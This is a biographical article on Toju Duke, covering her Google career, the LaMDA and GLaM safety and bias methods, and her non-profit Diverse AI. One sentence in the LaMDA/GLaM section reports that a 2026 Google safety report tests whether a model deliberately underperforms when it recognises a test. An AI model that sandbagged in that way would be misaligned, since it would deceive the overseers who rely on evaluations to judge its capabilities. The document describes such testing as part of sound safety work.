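# Toju Duke: from Responsible AI at Google to founding Diverse AI

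## From marketing to Google, and the move into Responsible AI

Toju Duke is a speaker, author and adviser on Responsible AI, the practice of finding and reducing the potential harms of AI systems during their development and use. These harms include unfair treatment, unsafe output and loss of privacy. Duke worked at Google for about ten years, first on advertising and travel products and then as a programme manager for Responsible AI. She left in 2023, the same year she founded Diverse AI, a volunteer-run non-profit.

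Duke came to AI ethics from the commercial side of Google, with degrees in sociology and marketing, and later left the company to work on who builds AI systems and whom their data represents. Much of the published information about her comes from a single biography, which speaker agencies reprint with small changes. Her own interviews and a few reports that carry dates are better evidence for the order of events.

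Some terms recur throughout her work. Training data are the text, images or other examples from which an AI model learns. A large language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write and converse. Bias here means a systematic difference in how an AI system treats or depicts groups of people. Duke often cites the example of a hiring tool at Amazon. In an interview for The Record's *Trying to wring the bias out of AI algorithms*, she explained that the tool had learned from data about men and so favoured men's CVs over women's.

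A programme manager coordinates related projects and their teams, while researchers and engineers build the systems. In Google's *How Sameer got back into tech and on our Responsible AI team*, a technical programme manager describes the job as working with researchers, ethicists and machine learning practitioners so that the company's products follow its AI principles. Duke gave The Record a similar account of her own job, saying that she worked with research teams to make sure their programmes included Responsible AI practices.

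### Education and early jobs

Duke told BusinessCloud that she had wanted to be a journalist or work in mass communications, but "was denied entry ...". On her SpeakerHub profile, a page for event organisers, she lists three degrees: a BSc in sociology and political science from Bayero University in Nigeria (2000 to 2004), an MA in international design, marketing and communication from the University of Huddersfield in England (2009 to 2010), and a Master of Artificial Intelligence from Bircham International University (2021 to 2023). Going by those dates, she studied for her only AI degree after she had begun working on AI at Google.

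Between her first two degrees, she worked for a non-profit in Nigeria. She said in Future Medicine's *Responsible AI an interview with Toju Duke* (2023) that she started as a secretary, decided within about a year that administrative work did not suit her, and moved to another department as a digital media editor. After a few years in that job, she left for Britain to take the Huddersfield course, which she credits with starting her marketing career.

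Duke's marketing jobs were junior and short. According to Champions Speakers Agency, her first was in 2010, as a business development and marketing assistant at Kajans Women's Enterprise. She was then a marketing assistant at Bargainz Central in 2011, and at TechEnergy Corp and TBG Learning in 2012. Another agency, Great British Speakers, lists the same jobs in similar wording, so the two accounts probably share a source and are not independent confirmation.

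### Advertising and travel products at Google

Duke joined Google in 2013 as a specialist in dynamic ads, which software assembles from an advertiser's web pages or product list. The date has some independent support from Metacast's *Toju Duke* (2022), where the notes to a podcast episode of 28 September 2022 list "Celebrating 9 years at Google" among the topics.

Duke changed jobs often. Champions Speakers Agency lists her as a shopping specialist in 2014 and a specialist in hotel ads for Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2015. In 2017 she became product lead for Google Travel in the same region. She later said she made these moves because she was looking for something that would challenge her.

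DataEthics4All's *Toju Duke*, a profile from that period, describes her work as product lead as go-to-market strategy for emerging products, meaning plans for bringing a new product to customers, rather than designing or engineering travel software. Duke told Future Medicine that she later moved from Google's sales organisation to Google Research, so she changed profession as well as team.

### Her account of the change

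Duke's move into Responsible AI began with a training course. She said on Audible's podcast *Ethics in AI* that Google offered machine learning training to non-technical staff, and that she went out of curiosity about the "ML hype". In 2026 she told the podcast host Valeriya Pilkevich, in *Toju Duke on Why Responsible AI Is a Business Strategy*, that she was fascinated by a kind of programming in which the developer gives some direction and the system works out its own output. She could not understand why people were not talking about it more, and started to do so herself.

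In those conversations she learned that AI systems trained on inaccurate data were producing inaccurate results, which did the most harm to underrepresented groups, her term for people whose share of the AI workforce or of training data is smaller than their share of the population. Duke told Pilkevich that she thought of her children and of how widely the technology spreads. She argued that a shop can take a faulty product off the shelf, but nobody can undo the damage once a faulty AI system is in use. She then approached Google's research team and got a job there as a programme manager.

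That recollection comes from several years later and makes the move sound like a single step. In an interview with Silicon Republic much nearer the time, Duke mentioned that the makers of Tiny Images, a data set built at MIT and New York University, had recalled it "last year" over racist and sexist labels. MIT withdrew the data set in the summer of 2020, so the interview dates from 2021. Duke described her move in stages. While still product lead for travel, she contacted the Responsible AI team and asked to join. After a couple of conversations, she began giving the team 20 per cent of her working time. By the time of the interview, she had moved across full time on a six-month assignment.

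The reasons she gave in 2021 are consistent with the later account but more specific. She had learned of people wrongly accused because a facial recognition system had insufficient data, and of recruitment software that favoured men. She also described financial software that had learned to treat people from certain postcodes as unable to afford a mortgage, so lenders rejected more applicants from poorer areas or offered them smaller loans. Another source of error, she said, was that the people who label training data bring their own prejudices to it.

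Duke spoke publicly about bias in AI before the transfer. In DataEthics4All's *Bias in AI in COVID 19 with Toju Duke*, a talk from about July 2020, the host introduced her as a Google product lead and did not mention a Responsible AI post. Duke discussed medical systems that predict how severe a patient's illness will become. She said that many of these systems analyse images and that most had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that she considered biased. She feared that they would serve Black patients badly in a pandemic that was already killing them at a higher rate. In the meantime, she said, if a model failed a large share of Black and Asian patients, hospitals should stop using it until someone had fixed it. She acknowledged that this would be difficult because there were too many patients for staff to manage without some automation.

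In the same talk she recommended two Google tools. Model cards are short documents that record what a model is for and how well it performs, and the What-If Tool lets people examine how a model behaves. She also said she planned to spend the next few months examining data sets for bias and drawing up best practices. She was therefore already interested in responsible AI, and arguing for documentation and testing, while she still held a commercial post.

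### Women in AI

Some of Duke's preparation came from outside Google. While working in Dublin, she volunteered for the Irish branch of Women in AI, an international non-profit that works to bring more women into the field. By the July 2020 talk, she was the branch's project manager. She also led a group of professionals who worked on AI problems affecting people of colour. She told Silicon Republic that this experience gave her the confidence to write to the Responsible AI team, but the 2026 version doesn't mention this. She had no technical degree or research record, so the volunteer work was probably the most relevant experience she could offer.

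Duke told Future Medicine that she was a manager in the Irish chapter of Women in AI from 2020 to 2021 and then led the UK chapter for a year. The Metacast notes of September 2022 list her as an ambassador for Women in AI UK. Steph Wright, who led the organisation's work in Scotland, later co-founded Diverse AI with her. Wright told BusinessCloud that the two left Women in AI because they wanted to work on diversity beyond gender.

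Duke also had smaller ventures in the same years. She founded VIBE, a women's community for personal and professional development, and Refyne, which coached start-ups in marketing. She told Silicon Republic that she meant to shift Refyne towards helping organisations build ethical AI frameworks, which she expected to raise their profits as well as protect people. In *Toju Duke is committed to driving ethical AI frameworks* (2021), a profile published jointly by AI-on-Demand Platform and Women in AI, she also argued that such frameworks win users' trust and protect a company's reputation.

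### The organisation she joined

Google had published its AI Principles in 2018. They consisted of seven objectives, one of which was to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and a list of applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The company removed the weapons and surveillance pledges in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025), well after Duke had left.

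In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after a disagreement over a research paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says that Google fired her, while Jeff Dean, the head of the company's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and Google had accepted, according to Fortune (2020). By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against her treatment, MIT Technology Review reported. Duke does not mention the dispute when she tells Silicon Republic, Future Medicine and Pilkevich about her own move into Responsible AI.

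Google soon reorganised the work under a new centre of expertise on Responsible AI within Google Research, led by the engineer Marian Croak, as Moghadam (2021) announced in *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google*. Croak's researchers worked alongside a governance team that wrote policies and carried out ethical assessments. By March 2022 the two teams had more than 200 people in total, according to Jana (2022), in *Lift as you lead*. Croak told Jana that her staff measured how far product teams had adopted "smart practices", meaning methods already proven reliable elsewhere in the company. Silicon Republic used the same phrase to describe Duke's job in Dublin, which was to spread those practices, along with tools and processes, among product teams in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Duke later worked on LaMDA, one of Google's language models.

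### Two years or three

Published figures for how long Duke held the Responsible AI post differ. SpeakerHub's biography says she spent her "last three years" at Google in the role, and Pilkevich also said three years when introducing her. Duke said two years a few minutes later in the same episode, and had given Future Medicine the same figure in August 2023. The Record's introduction says she managed Responsible AI for nearly a decade, but that cannot be right because she spent most of that decade on advertising and travel. The writer seems to have mistaken her whole time at Google for her time in that job.

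Versions of Duke's shared biography differ on how long she had been a programme manager. The one Future Medicine printed in 2023 gives "the last couple of years", and Chartwell Speakers' *Toju Duke Keynote Speaker* has the same phrase. SpeakerHub's text is nearly identical but gives three years. It also credits her with a book from 2025, so it is the later version. The longer figure therefore entered the biography some time after she had left the job, and the text doesn't explain the change.

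Duke was still a product lead in July 2020 and had "recently left" Google by 7 August 2023, so she could have spent a full three years in Responsible AI only if she started within weeks of the July talk. Champions Speakers Agency dates the post to 2020, but her first work for the team was part-time. On an undated panel, DataEthics4All's *The Impact of AI on Society*, the moderator introduced her as both a project manager in machine learning fairness and a regional product lead, which fits that part-time stage. She was working for the team full-time by the 2021 interview, and the AI-on-Demand Platform profile of 23 November 2021 gives programme manager as her only title at Google.

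Duke most likely worked full-time in Responsible AI for about two years, from some point in 2021 to the summer of 2023, after a part-time period that may have started in late 2020. Counting the part-time months would bring the total close to three years and would explain both figures, though Duke has not said that she counts this way. The month she began part-time work and the date the six-month assignment became permanent are unknown.

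## Responsible AI work on Google's language models, 2021 to 2023

The AI-on-Demand Platform profile of November 2021 describes Duke as designing Responsible AI programmes for Google's product teams and doesn't mention large models. By September 2022, according to the Metacast episode notes, her work also covered research teams and focused on large language models, natural language processing (software that handles human language) and generative models, which produce new text or images. A biography from her time at Google, on the site of the search marketing conference BrightonSEO, describes her as leading Responsible AI programmes across product and research teams, mainly on large models. The podcast Hub & Spoken introduced her in similar terms in July 2023.

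These descriptions are general, and Duke has added little detail in public. Her most specific account is in the interview with The Record, where she said she had worked with the LaMDA team. She said the team wanted to run the model through Responsible AI benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, before releasing it. Some concerned professions, for instance whether the model called a nurse "he" or "she". Others counted how often its output mentioned women, men and non-binary people.

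Two papers that list Duke as an author describe this kind of work in more detail. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) set out a method for making a conversational model safer. In *GLaM*, first released in December 2021, Du, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured bias and offensive output in a different model but did not try to correct them. Duke also lists a third paper, on the language model PaLM, among her publications on SpeakerHub.

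### How LaMDA's safety process worked

LaMDA is a family of models for conversation. The largest has 137 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers trained LaMDA on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text, some of it offensive or dangerous. To make its replies safer, they fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

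They first wrote a list of safety objectives based on Google's AI Principles. The objectives covered risks of harm, such as encouraging self-harm or giving medical and financial advice, and unjust treatment of people because of characteristics such as race, caste or disability. They also covered harmful misinformation and opinions likely to cause strong disagreement, so supporting or opposing a political candidate counted as a violation.

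Crowdworkers and some Google employees then held 8,000 conversations with the model, totaling 48,000 turns. Some participants talked about anything they liked, some raised a topic they considered sensitive, and others tried to provoke an unsafe reply. Thoppilan and colleagues warned them beforehand that the chatbot had no active safety filter.

Three crowdworkers rated each reply, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether it violated each objective. A reply passed only if at least two of the three answered "no" for every objective, so two answers of "yes" or "maybe" on a single objective were enough to fail it.

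Of the 48,348 replies the raters assessed, 41,810 counted as safe, or about 86 per cent. They marked 5,570 as harmful, 2,560 as biased and 1,260 as misinformation, and some replies had more than one label. Many of the conversations were attempts to make the model fail, so the share of unsafe replies doesn't estimate what an ordinary user would have seen.

The researchers used the ratings to train LaMDA to score its own replies. Each training example contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality such as "unsafe" or "interesting", and the raters' score, which the model learned to predict. Scoring a reply took little extra computation because the model had already processed the conversation to write it.

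In use, LaMDA generated several candidate replies and discarded any whose predicted safety fell below a set threshold. It ranked the rest with this formula:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

P is the model's estimate of the probability that a reply has the quality in brackets. A sensible reply makes sense in context and does not contradict what came before. A specific reply fits this conversation and would not suit most others. An interesting reply is likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity. Thoppilan and colleagues gave sensibleness three times the weight of each other quality because they found that this worked well across their measures.

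Suppose, with invented numbers, that reply A has probabilities of 0.9 for sensible, 0.5 for specific and 0.2 for interesting. Its score is 3 × 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.4. Reply B is less likely to be sensible, at 0.7, but has 0.9 for specific and 0.8 for interesting, so it scores 3 × 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 3.8. LaMDA would choose B, unless the safety filter had already removed it. Safety is not part of the formula, so a high score cannot compensate for a reply being unsafe.

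The researchers also used the model's ratings to clean up some of its training data. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue, kept the 800,000 rated safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned LaMDA to write similar replies. This made the model less likely to produce unsafe candidates for the filter to catch.

### What fine-tuning changed, and what it missed

Thoppilan and colleagues compared models with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters. Larger models held better conversations, but size alone did little to improve safety. Their explanation was that a model trained only to predict the next piece of text reproduces both the safe and unsafe patterns in its sources. Fine-tuning on human-labelled data improved safety at every size, although this data amounted to less than 0.001 per cent of the original training data. LaMDA still remained well behind crowdworkers asked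 to write safe replies to the same prompts.

The researchers published selected replies from before and after fine-tuning. When asked for the best career path for a woman, the original model suggested nursing, though it added that this depended on what she liked. The fine-tuned model responded with a question about what she enjoyed doing. Duke's nurse example concerns the same stereotype.

Progress is less clear in another pair of replies. When a user said they felt depressed, the original model suggested several activities, then calling a friend, and finally seeing a psychiatrist. The fine-tuned model recommended stand-up comedy. The safety objectives discouraged medical advice, which may have contributed to the weaker answer, though the researchers did not examine this case. They acknowledged that some fine-tuned replies were still problematic.

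To reduce false statements, the researchers trained LaMDA to check its draft replies with a search system, a calculator and a translator, and to rewrite them using the results. With this training, 73.2 per cent of the replies that made claims about the outside world could be traced to a known source, though a traceable claim could still be wrong if its source was wrong.

The safety method had limits relevant to Duke's later arguments about representation. The researchers wrote the objectives for American society and recruited all participants in the United States. People aged 25 to 34 made up 34 per cent of the safety raters and 56 per cent of the volunteers who answered a survey after conversing with the model. None of those volunteers was 65 or older. Thoppilan and colleagues did not study patterns of disagreement among raters, so the majority rule could hide a consistent objection from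 a smaller group.

They also combined all the objectives into one safety score, so a developer could not tell whether a model had become less insulting but more prone to misinformation, and could not weight one objective more than another. The rating was pass or fail, which meant a mildly offensive remark counted the same as a dangerous instruction.

Researchers can find some biases only by comparing many of a model's outputs, as Du and colleagues did with GLaM. Thoppilan and colleagues gave the example of a model whose replies about management rarely mention women as chief executives. Each reply might pass all the safety objectives, yet together the replies would misrepresent who runs companies.

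### GLaM's three bias tests

GLaM was mainly an attempt to make very large models more efficient to train and run. The largest version has 1.2 trillion parameters but uses only about 8 per cent of them for each piece of text. In its "mixture of experts" design, many layers contain 64 small networks, and the model picks the two best suited to the text. Training it took about a third of the energy that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Du and colleagues reported three tests in a short section on ethics and bias.

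In the first test, they gave the model unfinished sentences about people of different genders, races and religions, such as "She was very", and generated 800 continuations for each prompt. Software then picked out the descriptive words and counted them. "Pretty" was the most common word for "she", with 232 appearances, and "beautiful" came fourth with 148. Neither was among the ten most common words for "he", where "much" and "great" came first. The two top-ten lists shared seven words, and the clearest difference between them was that the model described women by their appearance. The counts are approximate because nobody checked the software's choices by hand.

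The second test used WinoGender, a benchmark that measures whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The mechanic called the customer because she had found the fault," the context indicates that "she" is the mechanic, but a model that relied on stereotypes might choose the customer. GLaM answered 71.7 per cent of the questions correctly after seeing one worked example, while GPT-3 had scored 64.2 per cent. GLaM's accuracy was 70.8 per cent on sentences with "he", 72.5 per cent on those with "she", and 71.7 per cent both on sentences that matched occupational stereotypes and on those that went against them.

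This small gap is compatible with the strong link between "she" and "pretty" because the two tests measure different things. A WinoGender sentence has a right answer, which the model can find from the context whatever associations it has learned about women and mechanics. The prompt "She was very" can be completed in many ways and gives almost no context, so the model continues with words that often follow such phrases in its training data. A model could therefore interpret every pronoun correctly and still tend to describe women by their looks.

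Du and colleagues suggested that the equal scores might mean large models of this design rely less on superficial statistical patterns. The word counts are a reason for caution, since gendered patterns remained strong in the text GLaM wrote. The model also got more than a quarter of the answers wrong, so equal accuracy is a modest achievement.

The third test measured how often the model produced toxic text, meaning text that readers would probably find rude or disrespectful. The researchers took 10,000 sentence openings from a data set drawn from Reddit and generated 25 continuations for each. They scored the continuations with Perspective, a tool that estimates the probability that readers would consider a text toxic.

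GLaM's continuations tended to be more toxic when the opening was more toxic. Even after a harmless opening, at least one of its 25 continuations was very likely to score as toxic. Repeated sampling makes a rare fault more likely to appear. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of producing toxic text each time, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts would be about 22 per cent. Du and colleagues thought that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for many applications.

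Toxicity changed little with model size, much like safety in the LaMDA experiments. The GLaM team did not add a safety filter or fine-tune the model to correct the problems it found. Its tests showed developers which problems they would need to deal with before using the model in a product.

Google's safety testing is much broader today. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments of whether the model could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials and whether it deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test, as well as testing by independent outsiders.

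### What Duke's authorship shows

Duke is one of 27 authors on the GLaM paper and one of 60 on the LaMDA paper. Neither paper's main text explains what each author did, so her authorship shows only that she took part in both projects. In both lists, her name appears near those of researchers who had published on bias in language models, such as Kellie Webster on GLaM and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran on LaMDA. That fits her job title, but the order of names is weak evidence of what she worked on.

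Duke's account to The Record supports her involvement with LaMDA. However, the tests she described, on professions and on how often a model mentions each gender, are closer to the published GLaM tests than to LaMDA's main safety results, which came from crowdworkers' ratings. The LaMDA team may have run further benchmarks without reporting them alongside those results. Duke, who was speaking a couple of years later, may also have combined two projects that ran at about the same time.

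A programme manager could have contributed a good deal without designing either model. For LaMDA, someone had to arrange a supplier of crowdworkers, consent forms, trial runs of the rating task and a check by fairness specialists. Programme managers normally coordinate such work, but no public record shows that Duke did these tasks. In *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, Croak (2023) described benchmarks, documentation and studies of social impact for several large models, including GLaM and PaLM. She credited programme managers, along with researchers and engineers, for her department's work that year, but did not name individuals.

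Later descriptions make Duke's role sound grander. *AI can improve lives, but only if it's built responsibly*, a University of Birmingham report on a lecture she gave, calls her a "former Responsible AI Lead at Google". Readers could take this to mean that she ran the department, which Croak led. Duke's biography on Maven, a site for online courses, describes her as "leading Google's early frontier AI models", meaning the most advanced models of their time.

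Duke's Maven biography says she led the large models themselves, whereas her biographies from 2022 and 2023 say she led Responsible AI programmes that focused on them. The papers do not support the Maven claim. The GLaM paper lists Nan Du, Yanping Huang and Andrew Dai as equal main contributors, and the LaMDA paper does not identify Duke as a leader of that project. The older description is more accurate. She managed Responsible AI programmes at Google and took part in the research on at least two of its early large language models.

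## Founding Diverse AI and leaving Google

Duke set up Diverse AI while she still worked at Google. CorpSignals' *Diverse Ai Cic*, a summary of company filings, dates Diverse AI's incorporation to 20 April 2023. The organisation held launch events in London on 21 June and Edinburgh on 28 June. Carter's *Diverse AI Inspires at its Scottish Launch Event*, from the day after the Edinburgh event, describes Duke as programme manager for Responsible AI at Google.

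She had left Google by 7 August 2023, when Future Medicine published its interview with her. If the job title Carter gave for her was current, she left no earlier than the end of June. She told Future Medicine that she wanted a career as a speaker and adviser on Responsible AI, because she considered AI the most profound technology of the day and thought it needed a responsible foundation. She did not mention a dispute with Google or say that she had left to run Diverse AI.

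### Steph Wright and the move beyond gender

Duke's co-founder, Steph Wright, was head of the Scottish AI Alliance, which carries out Scotland's national AI strategy. The Alliance is a partnership between the Scottish Government and The Data Lab, an innovation centre. Wright had worked on the strategy since 2019 and became head of the Alliance in 2021, according to *Top women in tech* (Villegas, 2023). She had earlier worked in astrophysics, film and television production, and genomics.

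Duke and Wright met through Women in AI. Wright recalled in *Reading about an industry dominated by tech bros ignited a passion* that a colleague introduced them in 2022, when Duke was ambassador for the newly relaunched UK chapter. After several video calls, Wright became the chapter's regional lead for Scotland. They had therefore worked together for little more than a year when they launched Diverse AI.

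Wright already wanted the Scottish branch to reach other marginalised communities as well as women, and she stressed that people who don't write code, such as project managers, policy specialists and marketers, also work in AI. She told BusinessCloud that she and Duke later left Women in AI because they "have other intersectional characteristics", meaning that they belong to more than one group that faces disadvantage. Carter reported that at the Edinburgh launch, the founders' idea of diversity also covered race, sexual orientation, social class and religion.

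Wright told the same audience that efforts to widen access to AI usually focus on technical jobs or founding companies, although the industry also depends on product managers, marketers and administrators. Duke, for example, reached Google's research organisation without a technical degree.

### The case for diverse teams and data

Duke and Wright argued that AI systems harm people when the people building them are too alike and when the training data leave people out. Wright told BusinessCloud that people with similar backgrounds will design a product that suits them, although most products are meant for a wider public.

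Duke connected the two problems in her interview with The Record. She said that people who assemble a data set tend, without malice, to include others who look and sound like them or belong to their social circle. Correcting the result is expensive. To represent people in the global South properly, a company would have to send someone to photograph them and learn about their cultures, and Duke thought most companies saw too little profit in doing so.

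Carter supported the argument about teams with figures from McKinsey's 2022 survey on AI. Women made up 27 per cent of teams developing AI, and racial or ethnic minorities made up 25 per cent. Twenty-nine per cent of respondents worked for organisations with no minority employees on such teams. Duke told The Record that the teams were "literally 90% white men", which cannot be true on average if more than a quarter of their members are women, though it may be true of some teams. The McKinsey figures are now four years old, so they describe the industry at the time of the launch better than the industry today.

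Research supports the argument about data more strongly than the one about teams. In the field experiment *Biased Programmers?* (2020), engineers built prediction algorithms, some with better training data than others. Biased data caused most of the bias in the results. Better data helped directly, but a third of its benefit came from leading engineers to work longer and respond more to incentives.

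The same experiment found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. Engineers who showed little unconscious prejudice on the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link certain ideas, did no better. Simple reminders about bias made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their errors less variable, but had little effect on the bias itself. Programmers who understood technical guidance about bias did reduce it. These results suggest that a change in hiring may not fix the problem without better data or training.

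Those comparisons were between individual engineers, but Wright was talking about what happens when people with different backgrounds discuss a product. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Pairs of participants prioritized proposed features for a software project. LGBTQ-diverse pairs more consistently rejected features that risked unfair treatment and based their reasoning on inclusion and non-discrimination. The experiment covered only one kind of diversity and measured decisions about what to build rather than bias in a finished system.

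Practitioners also tend to believe that mixed teams help. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026), a study of real working environments, identifies six roles that diversity plays in AI development. It concludes that diversity "might help reduce algorithmic biases" because team members question assumptions and notice hidden problems in the data. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) treats a lack of developer diversity as a "smell", a software term for a sign that something may be wrong. It separately lists the failure to consider the variety of people who will use a system. A fairly uniform team could correct this second fault through better data and testing, without changing its membership.

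These studies suggest that a diverse team may be more likely to notice problems early but still needs good data to fix them. Both parts of Diverse AI's mission are therefore reasonable. The data projects have better evidence but cost much more than events and networking.

### How the organisation works

Diverse AI is a community interest company, a type of UK company that must use its assets and profits for a stated community benefit. It has no shareholders. FutureScot's *Scottish chapter of ‘Diverse AI’ prepares for launch in Edinburgh* describes it as volunteer-run and driven by its members. CorpSignals lists two employees but warns that its numbers may be inaccurate. Donations and event sponsors pay for much of the work.

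Anyone can join Diverse AI for free. At the launch, the founders hoped to add a paid membership in August 2023 that would include a place in a public directory of people working in AI. BusinessCloud described membership as completely free several months later, and Diverse AI's *Memberships* now lists the directory among the ordinary benefits. Members can also join a Slack discussion group, attend and speak at events, and volunteer to run programmes. The organisation describes a mentoring scheme as "coming soon".

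The community programme began with LGBTQ+ people, under Dawn Hunter, who was also a project manager at the Scottish AI Alliance. Hunter's team contacted LGBTQ+ student officers at British universities and invited students to online events where they could meet people working in AI. The choice was partly practical. Diverse AI's *Community Empowerment* explains that the team was small, relied on personal networks and hoped to reuse the approach for other groups. The team invited volunteers to become "community champions" for groups they belonged to.

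Turner reported in *New Not-for-profit, 'Diverse AI', Set to Launch in Edinburgh* that the education programme would include a collection of learning materials and an AI literacy initiative. The programme's most visible products have been a workshop and a series of free webinars.

Chandrima Ganguly led the first research project. Diverse AI's *Summer 2023 Research Mixer* (2023) announced her proposal for a framework that would let developers rebuild existing AI systems with their users' participation. By early 2024, BusinessCloud described the research as an effort to create a benchmark for large language models and a data set representing marginalised communities. Neither Diverse AI's list of events nor later profiles of Duke mention a finished framework or benchmark.

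### What it has done since 2023

Most of the organisation's known activity consists of events. The main ones, from Diverse AI's *Events* and the launch reports, are these:

| Date | Activity | Partner or sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Launches in London and Edinburgh | Radically Digital (London), CodeClan (Edinburgh) |
| July and August 2023 | Research meetings in London and online | EY (London meeting) |
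| November 2023 | Edinburgh event on unconventional routes into AI | The Data Lab |
| February 2024 | Introductory AI workshop in London | Salesforce |
| 2024 | Online discussion in the Alan Turing Institute's AI UK Fringe | Patterns in Practice |
| Summer 2024 | Networking event in London | Dentsu |
| Undated | Panel during London Data Week on whether AI benefits society | Gate One |
| Summer 2025 | Networking event in London | BigSpark |

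The webinars, numbered up to six, covered subjects such as computer vision, cyber security and AI in the workplace. Volunteers and outside experts did much of the speaking. For example, Ruth Ikwu represented the organisation on the London Data Week panel as its AI education project lead, according to Diverse AI's *Come, join us for an engaging discussion followed by networking drinks*.

Shortly before the February 2024 workshop, BusinessCloud reported that Diverse AI had more than 250 members, which is the clearest measure of its size. That is a respectable number for a volunteer group less than a year after its launch. The figure doesn't measure how many members were active or whether the organisation helped anyone enter or stay in an AI career. Diverse AI's published accounts of its events include no attendance figures or follow-up surveys, so its effect on the workforce is unknown.

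CorpSignals lists Wright's directorship of Diverse AI as ending on 11 August 2025. According to her author biography in *AI and Women in Scotland's Future*, she stepped back to concentrate on Our AI Collective, another community interest company, which she co-founded to give the public a voice in decisions about AI (Wright, 2026). Diverse AI now has one director. It remains an active company and filed its annual confirmation statement in April 2026.

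### The image-data projects

Duke described two image projects to Pilkevich in 2026. For the first, her team downloaded part of an open-source image data set and looked at who appeared in it. She said it consisted mostly of white men, with a few white women and very few Black or Indian people. She seems to have put the dominant group at about 90 per cent, though her wording is muddled. She also said there were very few gay people, perhaps none, but nobody can reliably judge sexual orientation from a photograph. She didn't name the data set or explain how the team classified the images, so other researchers cannot check the 90 per cent figure.

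Her general point is well supported, though. Widely used image collections such as ImageNet and Open Images contain far too few pictures from India, China, Africa and South-East Asia for their populations. COCO, another common collection, is heavily skewed towards men and people with lighter skin. The imbalance affects how well software works. In tests on images from 264 households around the world, object recognition was less accurate in lower-income countries.

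Duke attributed the imbalance to the source of the pictures. Many data sets come from photographs that people in Western countries uploaded to sites such as Flickr, which leaves out people without internet access. The second project is meant to fill that gap with five million images. Diverse AI would pay photographers in the global South to visit remote areas and photograph people, their surroundings, and events such as weddings and funerals, then put the images online for anyone to use. Duke sees this as a way to preserve cultures with no digital record as well as to improve AI.

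Using local photographers could change how data sets show Africa. *Flickr Africa*, a study of photographs tagged with African locations, found that visitors had taken many of them. A data set can therefore contain more pictures of Africa and still show it mainly as outsiders see it.

The project has no secure funding. Duke told Pilkevich that it would need a lot of capital that the organisation did not have, and she described the photography as a plan, without mentioning any pictures already taken. The speaker agency JLA, however, says in a 2026 profile that Duke is building a data set with the images and cultures of the 2.6 billion people who lack internet access. Five million images would be one for every 520 of those people, so the data set would be a sample, and its value would depend on how carefully the organisers chose the places and people.

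Duke said Google had already turned down a similar proposal because it would have cost more than $1 million and had too few uses. She did not say how many images Google would have collected. For five million images, for example, $1 million would leave 20 cents each to cover the photographer's fee, travel, labelling and storage.

Synthetic data is a cheaper option. Duke told The Record that developers could use software to turn a small set of real photographs into many more pictures of people from the same cultures. She considered this method useful but not a complete answer. The generated images can only be as representative as the photographs they are based on, so someone would still have to take good photographs first.

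### Consent, copyright and Diversity in Faces

Duke cited IBM's Diversity in Faces data set to explain why companies hesitate to build such collections. She said IBM took the pictures from the internet without owning or licensing them, and withdrew the data set after a backlash.

IBM released the collection in 2019 with about a million photographs from Flickr, which their owners had published under Creative Commons licences. These licences let other people reuse a work on certain conditions. But copyright normally belongs to the photographer, and the person in the picture may never have agreed to its use in facial recognition research, or even known that it was online. According to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, many developers mistakenly assume that a Creative Commons licence also settles questions of privacy.

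Paying photographers would solve the copyright problem for Diverse AI if their contracts allowed the images to be shared, but the people photographed would still need to consent. They would have to understand what an AI data set is and that strangers could use their faces for purposes they might dislike, including surveillance. This would be hard to explain to someone who has never been online, and at a wedding or funeral the photographer would have to explain it to many people at once. Consent would also be difficult to withdraw later. Duke argues that nobody can recall a faulty AI system once it is in use, and the same is true of an open data set that other people have copied. She did not tell Pilkevich how the project would handle consent.

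Parts of the plan have worked in smaller projects. Dollar Street, which began at the Gapminder foundation, contains 38,479 photographs of homes and household objects from 63 countries, taken by volunteers and professionals. In November 2025 Sony AI presented a collection of more than 10,000 images of people, as Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported. The almost 2,000 participants, from 81 countries or regions, received detailed information about the project and its risks before agreeing to take part, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*.

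Duke told Pilkevich that nobody had attempted a project like hers. That is fair of its size and its focus on people who are entirely offline, but others have already paid attention to geography and consent. Sony's collection is for testing models, which takes far fewer pictures than training them. Diverse AI's would be about 500 times larger, and the volunteer organisation would have to obtain informed consent on that scale without Sony's money.

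## Books, advisory work and public positions, 2023 to 2026

Apress, a technical publisher, released Duke's first book on 17 August 2023, within weeks of her departure from Google. In its author note, Apress still described her as a programme manager there, so she probably wrote most of the book while she held the job. *Building Responsible AI Algorithms* (Duke, 2023) is for people who build AI models, people who want to know how algorithms come to cause harm, and policymakers drafting rules. The paperback has 190 pages.

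### A framework for people who build models

The book has three parts. The first covers responsibility, AI principles and data. Duke starts from the everyday meaning of responsibility, carrying out a duty or job someone has given you, and mentions parents, lawyers and healthcare workers. The second and longest part covers implementation, with chapters on fairness, safety, human review, explainability, privacy and robustness, which is a model's ability to keep working when conditions change. The last part is a single chapter on ethics. One bookseller's contents list differs slightly and includes a separate chapter on the framework itself.

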